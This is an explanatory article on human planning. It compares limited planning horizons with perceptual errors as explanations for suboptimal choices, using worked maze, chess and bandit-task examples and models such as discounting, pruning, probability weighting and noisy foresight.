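# Why people fall short of optimal play: limited planning horizons and limits of perception

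## Optimal play and the two proposed limits

Planning means choosing an action by thinking through what may follow from it. Psychologists and cognitive scientists study human planning with board games such as chess, with gambling tasks and with small laboratory puzzles, because in these settings they can often identify the best choice. People frequently choose something else. One proposed explanation is a limited planning horizon, which means that people consider only the next few steps. Another is a perceptual limit, which means that they misjudge or overlook something in the situation, such as a number, a probability or a pattern on a board.

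Optimal play is the standard for judging people's choices. It means making the choices that maximise expected reward, given the rules, the available information and unlimited computation. Expected reward is the average reward across possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, so an optimal player can still lose through bad luck.

### Planning as a decision tree

A planning problem consists of states, actions and rewards. In chess, a state is a position, an action is a legal move, and the reward is the result of the game. In some tasks the current state and action fully determine the next state, while in others it also depends on chance. In *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning*, Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues (2026) define planning as mentally simulating the consequences of possible courses of action and selecting the one with the highest expected value.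 Most models of planning represent the possible action sequences as a decision tree, in which nodes are situations and branches are actions or chance outcomes.

In a simple example, a player makes two choices, can see all the point values from the start, and wants as many points as possible. Going left first earns 4 points and leads to a choice between 1 point and nothing. Going right first earns 1 point and leads to a choice between 8 points and 2.

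A planner solves such a game by calculating backwards. The better option at the end of the left branch is worth 1, and the better option at the end of the right branch is worth 8. Adding the first payments gives 4 + 1 = 5 for left and 1 + 8 = 9 for right, so right is the best first move. A longer game needs the same calculation, repeated one step at a time from the last choice to the first. The planner averages over outcomes where chance intervenes, and assumes the reply that is worst for the player where an opponent moves.

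Optimal play is hard to calculate when the tree is large. K options at each of N steps give K to the power N possible sequences. The game above has 2² = 4, but ten options at each of ten steps give ten billion. Backward calculation saves work when different sequences lead to the same state, since the planner needs to value that state only once. But there can still be too many states. Kuperwajs and colleagues put the number of unfinished positions at about 1.2 × 10¹⁶ for four-in-a-row, a relative of tic-tac-toe played on a four-by-nine board.

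The American social scientist Herbert Simon made this problem the starting point for a theory of choice. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), he objected to the "economic man" of economic theory, who knows his options and can compute which is best. He wanted a model that fitted the information and computing capacity people really have. In one of his examples, chess, he estimated that sixteen moves from the middle of a game, eight by each side, allow about 10²⁴ legal variations. By looking for clearly won positions and then checking the opponent's replies, he cut the number he had to examine to fewer than 100 in each of two test positions. The term "bounded rationality" dates from 1957, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*. Simon later defined it to cover limits of both knowledge and computational capacity. In the 1955 paper, he had already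 distinguished the alternatives open to a person from the smaller set that the person "considers" or "perceives".

### One wrong move with two possible causes

A player of the small game may go left because their planning horizon, or how far ahead they consider consequences, is too short. A player following a myopic rule, which considers only the next step, compares 4 with 1 and goes left. But a player who works through the whole tree and misreads the 8 as a 3 also goes left.

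| Player | Value of left | Value of right | First move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal planner | 4 + 1 = 5 | 1 + 8 = 9 | Right |
| One-step planner | 4 | 1 | Left |
| Full planner who reads 8 as 3 | 4 + 1 = 5 | 1 + 3 = 4 | Left |

Misjudged probabilities can have the same effect. If the 8 arrives only 60% of the time, with nothing otherwise, going right is worth 1 + 0.6 × 8 = 5.8, which is still better than the 5 for going left. A player who treats the 60% chance as 45% values going right at 1 + 0.45 × 8 = 4.6 and goes left, despite having looked all the way to the end.

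Either limit could produce this move, but a second game can distinguish them. In this game, going right gives the 8 immediately and at most 1 afterwards. The one-step planner now compares 4 with 8 and goes right. The player who reads 8 as 3 still values left at 5 and right at 4, and so still goes left. Much of the experimental work on this question depends on finding problems like this one, where the two explanations predict different moves.

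Researchers have more often modelled one limit at a time. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (2026) cites a route-prediction model with a ten-step planning horizon. It cites models of biased attention, and a model of pedestrians who cross the road with noisy perception, as separate lines of work. *Approximate planning in spatial search* (Kryven, Yu and colleagues, 2024) is unusual in comparing a limited horizon with misperceived numbers and probabilities in a single task, searching mazes for hidden exits.

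Nobody can directly observe a person's planning horizon, so researchers usually report planning depth, an estimate of the horizon in steps or moves that they obtain from a fitted model. *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* (2025) ran planners with depths from 1 to 8 on gem-collecting puzzles and checked which planner best predicted each participant's first attempt. The best match was usually the shallowest planner able to solve the puzzle. A low estimate can therefore mean that the problem required little planning, and does not by itself show how far ahead the person could have looked.

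### How researchers establish the best choice

In small laboratory tasks, a computer can evaluate the whole decision tree. Sass, Gönner and colleagues (2025), in *Heuristic pruning of decision trees at low probabilities and probability discounting*, had people steer a spaceship among six planets, each of which added or removed fuel. Players made three moves per round and chose between two actions each time, so there were eight action sequences. One action could miss its target and land the ship on a neighbouring planet, which adds chance branches, but the tree is still small enough to calculate exactly.

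Bandit tasks, named after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine, need more care because the player does not know how often each machine pays. Steyvers, Lee and Wagenmakers, in *A Bayesian analysis of human decision-making on bandit problems* (2009), compared people with an optimal model for a fixed number of tries. The state in such a model includes what the player has learned so far, and information is valuable because it can improve later choices. Suppose machine A pays one point 55% of the time, while machine B is untried and every payout rate for it is equally likely. B's expected rate is 50%, so with one try left the player should choose A. With two tries left, the player should start with B. If B pays, its estimated rate rises to two thirds and the player stays with it; otherwise the player switches to A. This plan earns 0.5 + ½ × ⅔ + ½ × 0.55, or about 1.108 points on average, against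 1.10 from playing A twice. The result depends on the assumption about B's likely payout rates. An experimenter who calls a bandit choice suboptimal relies on such an assumption, and the participant may have made a different one.

For chess, exact answers exist only near the end of the game. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2016) uses a tablebase, a complete list of positions with up to six pieces and the result of each under best play. Programmers build tablebases by working backwards from finished games, as in the left/right example. The seven-piece version takes up more than a hundred terabytes. The paper counts a move as an error only if it turns a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss.

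Earlier in the game, researchers rely on chess engines, programs that search many moves ahead and score the positions they reach. The best engines are far stronger than any person, but their scores are estimates. An engine may score one move higher than another when both lead to the same result, and Anderson and colleagues point out that it would then be hard to defend calling the second move a mistake. Studies that use engines can cover whole games, but their standard for optimal play is less certain.

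The result of optimal play can sometimes be estimated for newly invented games. Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, collected 121 board games, almost all of them new to the participants, and could estimate this result for 78 of them.

### Other reasons for a poor choice

The player may also have gone left in the small game because they pressed a key at random, or because they favour the left-hand key whatever the numbers are.

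Limited memory may also explain why people fall short of optimal play. If the numbers disappear before the choice, a player may see the 8 correctly and then forget it. In bandit tasks, people have to remember earlier wins and losses. Zhang and Yu (2013), in *Forgetful Bayes and myopic planning*, found that the model that best captured people's choices combined gradual forgetting with a partly myopic decision rule. One person can have both problems, because forgetting affects what players believe about the machines, while the myopic rule affects how they act on those beliefs.

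A player may also have misunderstood the game. Someone who thinks it ends after the first choice should go left, and has planned correctly for the game they think they are playing. Kuperwajs and colleagues describe a similar dispute over a well-known task with two successive choices, where behaviour that looks like habit may come from planning with wrong assumptions about how the task works. Sass and colleagues gave participants a questionnaire after the spaceship game to identify those who had misunderstood the rules.

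The player may also have a different goal. In chess, two moves may both lead to a draw under best play, so the tablebase rates them equally, even if one sets the opponent a much harder problem. A player who hopes to beat a fallible opponent has good reason to prefer the move that sets the harder problem, a practice known as speculative play. In other positions, the same hope could justify a risk that the tablebase counts as an error.

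### Comparing explanations by their predictions

People do not make the same choice every time, so a model of their behaviour has to give probabilities. The usual method is the softmax rule. If V(a) is the value that a model assigns to option a, the probability of choosing it is

P(a) = exp(V(a)/τ) / Σ exp(V(b)/τ),

where the sum runs over all the available options b. The softmax temperature, τ, sets how random the choices are. Near zero, the player almost always takes the option with the highest value; when τ is very large, every option is about equally likely. For the ideal planner in the left/right game, who values right at 9 and left at 5, a temperature of 1 gives right 98% of the time and a temperature of 4 gives it 73% of the time. Occasional moves to the left are thus no evidence of either limit.

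Consistent moves to the left suggest that a player is not an ideal planner, because no temperature makes the ideal planner prefer left. Suppose someone goes left in 95 of 100 such games. A one-step planner, who sees 4 against 1, would do this at a temperature of 1. A player who reads 8 as 3, and so sees 5 against 4, would do it at a temperature of one third. Both models fit the choices equally well, and a hundred more rounds of the same game would not help distinguish them.

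To test the two models, researchers keep the fitted temperatures and predict choices in a game that was not used for fitting. In the version where going right immediately gives a reward of 8, the one-step model gives that choice a probability of 0.98, and the misreading model gives it 0.05. Researchers score each model by its held-out log-likelihood, which is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities it gave to the choices people actually made, counting only choices not used for fitting. If the person goes right, the one-step model scores −0.02 and the misreading model scores −3.05, so the one-step model does far better because its score is closer to zero.

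Scoring models on the same choices used to fit their parameters would favour the most flexible model. In *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, Wilson and Collins (2019) give the extreme example of a model with one parameter for every choice, which fits those choices perfectly but can't predict any others. Kryven and colleagues avoided this problem by dividing each person's decisions into five parts, fitting the models on four and testing them on the fifth, and repeating this until they had tested the models on every part.

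The temperature also absorbs whatever a model leaves out. Wilson and Collins simulated players with a preference for one side and found that a model without that preference gave worse estimates of its other parameters, including the temperature. Perceptual errors can affect the temperature in the same way. If a player reads the 8 as a 3 in one round and as a 10 in the next, the choices will vary, and a model that assumes accurate perception will treat the variation as randomness. *On the Origins of Suboptimality in Human Probabilistic Inference* (2014), a study of simpler judgements, addressed this problem by combining three decision rules with the presence or absence of sensory noise, inaccurate prior knowledge and lapses of attention. Comparing the resulting twenty-four models made it possible to assess each potential source of error separately.

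## Mathematical models of short horizons and imperfect perception

A mathematical model of a planning or perceptual limit changes one part of an ideal planner's calculation. Models of a short horizon leave out later consequences or give them less weight, while models of perceptual limits change the information that goes into the calculation. Applying each model to the same small problem shows how often these changes lead to the same mistake.

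### A choice between two rooms

The problem comes from the maze task of Kryven and colleagues, in which a player tries to reach a hidden exit in as few steps as possible. The exit is equally likely to be under any of the dark tiles, which lie in rooms. The player sees what is in a room only on reaching it. In this example, room A is 2 steps from the start and has 2 dark tiles, and room B is 5 steps from the start and has 6. The rooms are 7 steps apart. Once the player sees the exit, reaching it takes 1 more step.

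The expected cost of going to a room, in steps, is

C = s + p·e + γ(1 − p)·C(next).

Here, s is the number of steps to the room, p is the chance that the exit is there, and e is the number of steps to the exit once the player has seen it. C(next) is the cost of the best remaining route if the room is empty. The discount factor, γ, is 1 for an ideal planner.

Room A holds 2 of the 8 tiles, so p, the probability that the exit is there, is 0.25. If the exit is not in A, it must be in B, which takes 7 + 1 = 8 more steps to reach. Starting with A takes 2 + 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 8 = 8.25 steps on average, while starting with B takes 5 + 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 8 = 7.75. The best plan is to walk past the nearer room and start with B, because a player who starts with A has to make the long walk to B three times out of four.

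### Models of a short horizon

In the simplest model, a player looks a fixed number of steps ahead and counts everything beyond them as zero. In the maze, one step of planning is a visit to one room, however far away it is. A player with a planning depth of one compares 2.25 with 5.75 and goes to A. With a depth of two, the player sees the whole tree and goes to B. The model therefore predicts that performance drops sharply once a problem requires looking beyond the planning depth. Someone who looks three steps ahead should cope with any problem that needs three steps, but go wrong when the deciding consequence is at the fourth.

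The direction of the error depends on what lies beyond the planning horizon. Later consequences in the maze are negative, so leaving them out makes a route look better than it is. If a large reward comes at the end of a route, leaving it out makes the route look worse than it is.

A short horizon does not always lead to a bad choice. Kryven and colleagues also tested myopic rules that choose one room at a time. A player who always goes to the nearest room picks A, but one who always goes to the room with the most tiles picks B, the optimal choice, without any planning.

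#### Discounting as a chance of stopping

A discount factor γ shortens the horizon gradually by giving later costs less weight. With γ = 0.8, starting with A costs 2.25 + 0.8 × 6 = 7.05 and starting with B costs 5.75 + 0.8 × 2 = 7.35, so the player goes to A first. When γ is above 0.875, the player goes to B first.

The discount factor γ can also be read as the probability that a player keeps looking ahead. In *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012) describe a player who flips a biased coin at each level of the decision tree to decide whether to look further, and who counts everything beyond the stopping point as zero. If the chance of continuing is always γ, a consequence k steps beyond the first enters the calculation with probability γ^k. For γ = 0.8, this is 33% at five steps and 11% at ten. In a tree with no end, such a player considers 1/(1 − γ) steps on average,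 which is five when γ = 0.8.

Discounting only approximates this coin-flipping. A large tree has so many possible stopping points that averaging the player's choices over all of them is impractical, so Huys and colleagues instead multiply the value of the future by γ at each step, which physicists would call a mean-field approximation. In the maze, a player who flips coins with an 80% chance of continuing overlooks the walk from A to B one time in five, choosing A when that happens and B otherwise. A player who discounts by 0.8 compares 7.05 with 7.35 every time and always chooses A, so the same number can represent either an occasional lapse or a constant bias.

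#### Pruning

If a player has the same chance of stopping at each step of looking ahead, the weight given to a future outcome depends only on how many steps away it is. Huys and colleagues also consider a player who is more likely to stop after imagining a large loss. Their pruning model has one stopping probability for large losses and another for all other outcomes.

Suppose a move loses 100 points and the next one gains 140, for a net gain of 40. If the player looks beyond a large loss only half the time, the sequence seems to be worth −100 + 0.5 × 140 = −30, and they avoid it. Loss aversion, or weighting losses more than equal gains, could have the same effect if the player treated the loss as 170 points. Raising the later gain by 100 points would distinguish the two explanations, because the sequence would seem 100 points better to the loss-averse player but only 50 points better to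 the player who often stops looking after a large loss.

The player's choice depends on exactly where they cut the branch. If they count the 7-step walk between the rooms but ignore the single step after it, both routes in the maze come to 7.5 steps. In the four-in-a-row model that Kuperwajs and colleagues describe, pruning removes whole moves that look poor according to the heuristic value function, a quick estimate from visible features. A player who dismissed room B this way for looking too far away would go to A however carefully they planned the rest.

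#### A budget of nodes

Another model limits how many situations the player can examine in total. Kryven and colleagues built one with Monte Carlo tree search, a method that simulates many possible sequences and stores the results in a partial decision tree. One parameter sets how many nodes the search may sample, and another sets how much it explores options that do not currently look best. As the node limit rises, the model's cost estimates approach the optimal costs.

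Planning depth then depends on the number of options. Fourteen nodes are enough to cover three successive choices between two options, since 2 + 4 + 8 = 14. With five options each time, two successive choices need 5 + 25 = 30 nodes. People should therefore plan fewer steps ahead when they have more options, which a fixed-depth model would not predict.

A player can also divide the budget unevenly. In best-first search, the method used in the four-in-a-row model, the player always extends the sequence that currently looks best. With a budget of three nodes in the maze, the player would first value room A at 2.25 and room B at 5.75, then use the last node to look beyond A, which raises the estimate for A to 8.25. B now has the lower estimate, so the player correctly chooses B, but without having considered what happens if B is empty. With a budget of two, the player would have chosen A.

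Research on how best to divide such a budget generally favours depth. In large trees, according to Kuperwajs and colleagues, the best policy is to sample a few options at each level in order to reach deep levels. Sampling more broadly is slightly better only in poor environments and when capacity is low.

#### Planning first, then using learned values

Counting the future as zero is a strange thing to do for someone with experience of similar situations. Keramati, Smittenaar and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptive integration of habits into depth-limited planning defines a habitual-goal–directed spectrum*, propose that people plan for k steps and then rely on what they have learned. They call this "plan-until-habit". The value of an action is

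r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ₋₁ + γᵏQ,

where each r is a reward that the player foresees and Q is the learned value of the best action at the point where planning stops. If k is zero, the player acts purely from habit. If k is large enough to reach the end of the tree, they plan completely.

The player learns Q by trial and error. After each action, they change their estimate according to the rule

new Q = old Q + α(r + γQ′ − old Q),

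where r is the reward they have just received, Q′ is the learned value of the best action in the new situation, and α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. The expression in brackets is the prediction error, the difference between what happened and what the player expected.

Suppose a player in the maze looks only one room ahead and has learned that searches usually take another h steps if the first room is empty. The player expects a search to take 2.25 + 0.75h steps starting with A and 5.75 + 0.25h starting with B, and so chooses B if h is more than 7. The true value of h is 8, so a player with accurate experience chooses correctly despite looking only one room ahead. A player used to mazes with rooms close together might expect h to be 4, which gives 5.25 steps for A and 6.75 for B, and would wrongly start with A. This mistake comes from the combination of a short horizon and misleading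 experience.

Keramati and colleagues designed a three-stage task in which the predicted choices depend on whether players use learned values for what lies beyond their planning horizon or count it as zero. Players make two choices, and only the final stage can contain a reward. Each choice usually leads to one situation, but leads to another 30% of the time. A player who looked one step ahead and counted the rest as zero would have no preference between the two options at the first choice, since neither gives an immediate reward.

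A player's next first choice after a win can distinguish the other strategies. Suppose the first choice had its unusual result, and the player went on to win. Someone acting purely from habit repeats the choice, because it was followed by a reward. Someone who plans one step ahead and then relies on learned values switches, because the other option usually leads to the situation that came just before the win. A complete planner also considers the second transition, and switches if it had its usual result but repeats the first choice if it was unusual too.

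Planning depth may also change with practice. *Optimizing the depth and the direction of prospective planning using information values* models a player who looks further ahead only when the information is likely to be worth the effort. As learned values become more accurate, further planning is less likely to improve the choice, so the model predicts that experienced players gradually search less deeply. Stronger four-in-a-row players, however, appear to search more deeply, possibly because exact positions seldom recur in a board game and players have fewer chances to learn each position's value directly.

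### Models of perceptual limits

The player in the next group of models looks all the way to the end of the maze but works with inaccurate information.

#### Misjudging numbers

People can tell at a glance how many objects they see if there are very few, but they make characteristic errors with larger numbers. *Efficient numerosity estimation under limited time* describes how people tend to overestimate numbers slightly too large to identify at a glance and to underestimate large ones. It also describes how the spread of their estimates grows roughly in proportion to the number and shrinks when they have longer to look. Cheyette, Wu and Piantadosi (2024), in *Limited Information-Processing Capacity in Vision Explains Number Psychophysics*, attribute such errors to the limited capacity of vision.

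Kryven and colleagues used a number model based on a similar idea. It assumes that people need to represent small numbers much more often than large ones, with the probability P(n) of needing the number n proportional to 1/n². Let Q(k|n) be the probability of perceiving n objects as k. The model chooses the set of probabilities Q with the smallest average squared error, on condition that, for every n,

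Σ Q(k|n) log₂[Q(k|n)/P(k)] ≤ B,

where the sum runs over all possible estimates k. The left-hand side measures, in bits, how far looking at the objects has moved the player from what they would have guessed without looking. B is the most information they can take in. The solution is

Q(k|n) ∝ P(k) exp[−c(n − k)²],

where c is as large as the limit on information allows, and differs from one n to another. The exponential part favours estimates close to the true number, while P(k) favours small numbers because they are common.

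This one limit explains why people are accurate with small numbers and imprecise with large ones. Under the assumed frequencies, perceiving 2 exactly takes about 2.7 bits and perceiving 6 exactly takes about 5.9 bits. A player with a capacity of 4 bits can therefore be certain about two objects but has to approximate six. When the player has very little information, estimates also fall, because the player relies more on the assumed frequencies, in which small numbers are more common.

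Suppose the player sees the 6 tiles in room B as 4 but judges all distances correctly. The chance of finding the exit in A then seems to be 2 in 6, so starting with A appears to take 2 + 0.33 + 0.67 × 8 = 7.67 steps on average. Starting with B appears to take 5 + 0.67 + 0.33 × 8 = 8.33, so the player goes to A first. If the player saw the 6 tiles as 5, both routes would appear to take exactly 8 steps.

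An error this large requires a severe limit on perception. With about 1.15 bits, the model's average estimate is 4 for six tiles and 1.75 for two. If the player uses both estimates, the costs become 7.87 for A and 8.13 for B, so the player still prefers A. A player who counted the tiles would not make the mistake.

Many researchers base such models on the assumption that perception preserves as much information as possible about what a person sees, but *Endogenous precision of the number sense* describes this as one of several assumptions still under debate. The model above minimises squared error instead. Alternatively, precision may depend on what the person is trying to do, in which case errors measured in a counting task might not apply to a maze.

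#### Misjudging probabilities

A player may also see the right number of tiles but give the resulting probabilities the wrong weight. Kryven and colleagues represented this with a function proposed by the economist Drazen Prelec,

π(p) = exp(−|ln p|^β),

where π(p) is the weight that the player gives to a probability p. When β is 1, the weight equals the probability. When β is between 0 and 1, the function raises small probabilities and lowers large ones, and the crossover is always at 1/e, or about 37%. With β = 0.5, a 1% chance has a weight of 0.12 and a 99% chance has a weight of 0.90. Values of β above 1 have the opposite effect.

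In the maze, β = 0.5 turns 0.25 into 0.308 and 0.75 into 0.585. The weighted total for starting with A is then 2 + 0.308 × 1 + 0.585 × 8, or about 6.99, and for starting with B it is 5 + 0.585 × 1 + 0.308 × 8, or about 8.05. The player goes to A because the rooms seem more similar in size than they are, which makes the difference in distance matter more. The player makes this choice for any β below about 0.82.

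The two weights add up to only 0.89, so the results are no longer true averages. Because of this property, called subadditivity, probability weighting can have the same effect as discounting. If the player starts with A, the long walk afterwards has a weight of 0.585 instead of 0.75, as if the player had discounted it by 0.78. But if the player starts with B, the walk's weight is 0.308 instead of 0.25. Discounting can only reduce the importance of later steps, whereas probability weighting can reduce or increase it, depending on how likely those steps are.

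#### Overlooking features and adding noise

In a board game, the player cannot usually calculate to the end and has to estimate how good a position is. The four-in-a-row model does this with a heuristic value function,

V = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + noise,

where each f counts a particular type of pattern on the board, such as an unfinished line, and each w is the importance of that pattern. Before every move, the model randomly leaves some patterns out of the sum and then searches the decision tree using what remains. Kuperwajs and colleagues say that these feature omissions can be seen as lapses of selective attention. Looking further ahead does not bring an omitted pattern back, although the search may still reach the win or loss that it would lead to.

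A comparable error in the maze would be to ignore the sizes of the rooms. The player would then treat the rooms as equally likely to contain the exit and calculate costs of 6.5 for A and 9.5 for B. If the player made this error in three decisions out of ten and planned perfectly in the rest, they would choose A 30% of the time. Ignoring the distances to the rooms would do no harm in this maze, because the larger room is the right choice anyway.

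Noise in the value estimate has a different effect. If the two costs have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 1 step, the player chooses A 36% of the time, because the true difference is only half a step. More noise brings this closer to 50% but never above it. A softmax temperature of 1 gives 38%, so noise in the final values is hard to distinguish from random choice.

However, noise within a search can create a consistent bias. Suppose one route has a single continuation and another has ten, and all eleven are equally good. If the player's estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 1, the best-looking of the ten will seem about 1.5 units better than it is. The player will therefore tend to prefer the route with more continuations, even though each estimate is unbiased.

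The results for the maze are as follows.

| Model | Cost of A first | Cost of B first | First room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal play | 8.25 | 7.75 | B |
| Fixed depth of one room | 2.25 | 5.75 | A |
| Discount factor of 0.8 | 7.05 | 7.35 | A |
| Pruning of B at the start | 8.25 | Not considered | A |
| Best-first search, three nodes | 8.25 | 5.75 | B |
| One room, then a learned value of 4 | 5.25 | 6.75 | A |
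| Six tiles seen as four | 7.67 | 8.33 | A |
| Probability weighting, β = 0.5 | 6.99 | 8.05 | A |
| Room sizes ignored | 6.50 | 9.50 | A |
| Noise with a standard deviation of 1 | 8.25 on average | 7.75 on average | B, 64% of the time |

### Finding a maze that separates the models

Some of these models are equivalent in this maze. A player who misjudges the 7 steps between the rooms as 5 expects the rest of the search to take 6 steps instead of 8. The player then expects A to take 6.75 steps and B to take 7.25. A discount factor of 0.75 produces the same figures.

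A different maze can separate them. Suppose two rooms have the same number of tiles, are both 5 steps from the start, and are 10 steps apart. One is compact, so the exit is on average 1 step away once the player sees it. The other is long, so the average is 3 steps. Visiting either room first is optimal and takes 12 steps on average, because the player is equally likely to need the 1 step or the 3.

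With a discount factor of 0.8, starting with the compact room comes to 5 + 0.5 + 0.8 × 6.5 = 10.7, and starting with the long room comes to 5 + 1.5 + 0.8 × 5.5 = 10.9. The player now prefers the compact room, because this postpones the possible longer search, and later steps count for less. Probability weighting has no such effect, because both rooms have the same probability and so get the same weight. Misjudging the number of tiles makes no difference if the player makes the same error for both rooms, and misjudging the 10-step walk makes no difference because the walk is the same in either order. Kryven and colleagues included a maze based on this principle in their experiments.

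A planner with a fixed depth of one room also favours the compact room, at 5.5 against 6.5. Choices in the maze can therefore be evidence of a short horizon, but they don't show which form it takes.

### How poor foresight can look like discounting

The player who misjudged the walk between the rooms made a perceptual error, but because it affected a future step, it looked like a short horizon. In *Myopia and Discounting*, Gabaix and Laibson (2022) develop this idea into a general theory. They show that a person who cares as much about the future as about the present, but cannot predict it accurately, will behave as if they discounted the future.

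Let u be the true value of a reward that is t steps away. The person imagines the reward and estimates its value as x = u + ε, where ε is a normally distributed random error with mean zero, so the estimates are right on average. The variance of the error, v(t), increases with t because more distant events are harder to imagine. The person also knows from experience that rewards of this kind are normally distributed, with mean μ and variance σ².

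Bayes' rule combines the two sources of information. After the person has imagined the reward, the probability of any particular value u is proportional to

exp[−(u − μ)²/2σ²] × exp[−(x − u)²/2v(t)].

The product is another normal distribution, so its mean is at its highest point. Setting the derivative of the exponent to zero gives

(u − μ)/σ² = (x − u)/v(t).

Solving for u gives the person's best estimate,

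E[u|x] = μ + D(t)(x − μ), where D(t) = 1/(1 + v(t)/σ²).

This is called shrinkage, because the person moves the imagined value towards the average for rewards of that kind. Since x equals u on average, the average estimate is μ + D(t)(u − μ). If μ is zero, this is D(t) × u, the true value multiplied by a number between 0 and 1 that falls with distance. This has the same form as discounting, although the person has no preference for earlier rewards.

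Gabaix and Laibson illustrate the argument with a driver who sees a pothole in the distance. Swerving now would mean a loss of 2 units, while hitting the pothole would mean a loss of 4. Most potholes are small, with an average loss of 1 and a variance of 1, and the driver's view from a distance is poor, with an error variance of 9. D is therefore 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1, and the driver's estimate of the loss from hitting the pothole averages 1 + 0.1 × (4 − 1) = 1.3 units. This is less than the loss from swerving, so the driver stays on course and hits the pothole. The driver made the best decision they could with what they saw, although an observer could easily conclude that they did not care about the future.

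#### The shape of the discounting

The form of the discounting depends on how errors grow. If the variance rises in proportion to distance, discounting is hyperbolic, with D(t) = 1/(1 + αt), where α is the error variance added per step divided by σ². With α = 0.25, the weight is 0.8 at one step, 0.44 at five and 0.29 at ten. A constant discount factor of 0.8 gives the same weight at one step, but only 0.33 at five and 0.11 at ten. For noisy foresight to produce a constant discount factor, the error variance would have to grow exponentially, which Gabaix and Laibson consider an extreme assumption.

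The difference matters when people can change their minds. Suppose a person must choose between 5 points and 8 points that arrive four steps later. With α = 0.25, a person who can have the 5 points immediately values the 8 points at 8/2 = 4, and takes the 5. If both rewards are ten steps further away, their values are 5/3.5 = 1.43 and 8/4.5 = 1.78, so the person plans to wait for the 8. They will reverse this plan as the rewards come closer. Someone with a constant discount factor of 0.8 prefers the 5 points however far away the two rewards are.

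In this theory, such reversals happen because the person's view of the rewards becomes clearer, so the person has no reason to want to commit in advance. In other theories, the reversals are a sign of poor self-control, and a person who recognised the problem might pay for such a commitment.

#### What the argument assumes

The result depends on errors growing with distance and on the person knowing roughly how unreliable their foresight is. Someone who trusted every imagined value would choose erratically but would not undervalue distant rewards on average.

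It also depends on μ being close to zero. Gabaix and Laibson argue that this is often reasonable, since good and bad events are both common and even a pleasant event takes time that the person could have spent on something else. When μ is not zero, poor foresight can make a future reward seem more valuable than it is. If rewards are usually worth 1 and one is worth 0.5, the further away it is, the closer its estimated value is to 1.

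This matters in a maze, where the usual number of remaining steps is not zero. If searches usually take another 4 steps, a player who gives equal weight to what they foresee and what is normal (D = 0.5) will estimate the true 8 as 6 and go to A, like a player with a discount factor of 0.75. But if searches usually take another 12, the same player will estimate 10. They will then expect 9.75 steps for A and 8.25 for B, and make the optimal choice with even more confidence than an ideal planner. In the maze, noisy foresight has the same effect as a short horizon only when the remaining search is longer than usual.

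#### One explanation or two

When these conditions hold, a short horizon and imperfect perception can be compatible explanations. A low discount factor describes how a person chooses, and errors in imagining the future may be why they choose that way. Gabaix and Laibson prove that if a researcher assumed true discounting and fitted a standard model to such a person's choices, the researcher would recover D(t) as the discount function (after scaling it to equal 1 for immediate rewards). The model would fit the choices, but the researcher would be wrong about what caused them.

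Experiments can still test the theory by changing how well people foresee the future. People should appear to discount less when they have more time to think or more experience with the kind of problem they face. Gabaix and Laibson cite a study of monkeys that seemed to discount rewards by 10% per second in an abstract computer task, but discounted very little when the same delays were part of a foraging task. A fixed preference for early rewards would not explain this difference.

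The theory does not cover every type of short horizon. A player with noisy foresight still thinks about later steps but gives the result little weight, whereas a player with a fixed depth of one room never thinks about the second room. The two may make the same choices in the maze, but only the player with noisy foresight has reason to look at the second room before moving.

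## Experiments with bandit tasks

In a bandit task, players have to learn how likely each outcome is by playing, whereas in the maze they know this from the start. They choose repeatedly among several machines, each of which gives a point with a fixed probability, and they see a result only for the machine they chose. What they learn from each result helps only with later choices, so we would expect someone with a short planning horizon to care too little about it.

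### The value of information

Suppose that every payoff rate between 0 and 1 is equally likely at first, which statisticians call a uniform prior. After s wins and f losses, a machine's expected rate is (s + 1)/(s + f + 2). The order of the wins and losses makes no difference, so the state of the game consists of the counts for each machine and the number of choices left. If mᵢ is the expected rate of machine i, the most that a player can expect to earn from the remaining choices is

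V = maxᵢ [mᵢ(1 + V_win) + (1 − mᵢ)V_loss],

where V_win and V_loss are the values of V after a win or a loss on machine i. V is zero when no choices are left, so a computer can calculate it backwards. For four machines and fifteen choices, Steyvers and colleagues needed to consider only 35,876 different states.

Some experiments have no fixed last choice. Instead, the game continues after each choice with probability δ, which has the same effect on the best strategy as a discount factor of δ. Hudja and Woods (2025), in *Strategies in the multi-armed bandit*, describe the solution that Gittins and Jones found in 1974. The player can value each machine separately, using a number now known as the Gittins index, and should always choose the machine with the highest index. To find the index, the player considers every possible rule for when to stop playing the machine, and takes the highest value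 of

expected discounted reward before stopping / expected discounted number of plays before stopping.

For an untried machine and a δ of 0.96, one possible rule is to stop if the first play loses and otherwise to continue for as long as the game lasts. The first play is worth 0.5. Half the time it wins, which raises the expected rate to two thirds, and the later plays have a total weight of 0.96/0.04 = 24. The expected reward is then 0.5 + 0.5 × ⅔ × 24 = 8.5, the expected discounted number of plays is 1 + 0.5 × 24 = 13, and the ratio is 0.65. Another stopping rule might do better, so the index is at least 0.65. This is higher than the machine's expected rate of 0.50 because the player can stop if the machine turns out to be poor.

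### A partly myopic rule

The knowledge gradient rule is much easier to calculate. It values each machine as if the current choice were the last chance to learn anything, after which the player would always choose the machine that then looked best. If n choices remain after the current one, the value of machine i is

mᵢ + n × (expected highest rate after trying i − highest rate now).

Suppose machine A has won twice and lost once, so its expected rate is 3/5 = 0.60, while machine B is untried and has an expected rate of 0.50. If the player tries B and wins, B's rate rises to 0.667 and the player stays with it. If B loses, its rate falls to 0.333 and the player goes back to A. After a try of B, the best available rate will average ½ × 0.667 + ½ × 0.60 = 0.633, an improvement of 0.033 for each later choice. Trying A again brings no improvement, because A will look at least as good as B whatever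 happens. If n choices remain after this one, A is worth 0.60 and B is worth 0.50 + 0.033n, so a player who follows the rule tries B only if n is more than three.

A purely myopic player compares A's 0.60 with B's 0.50 and chooses A, no matter how many choices remain. The player would switch to B only if further losses brought A's rate below 0.50.

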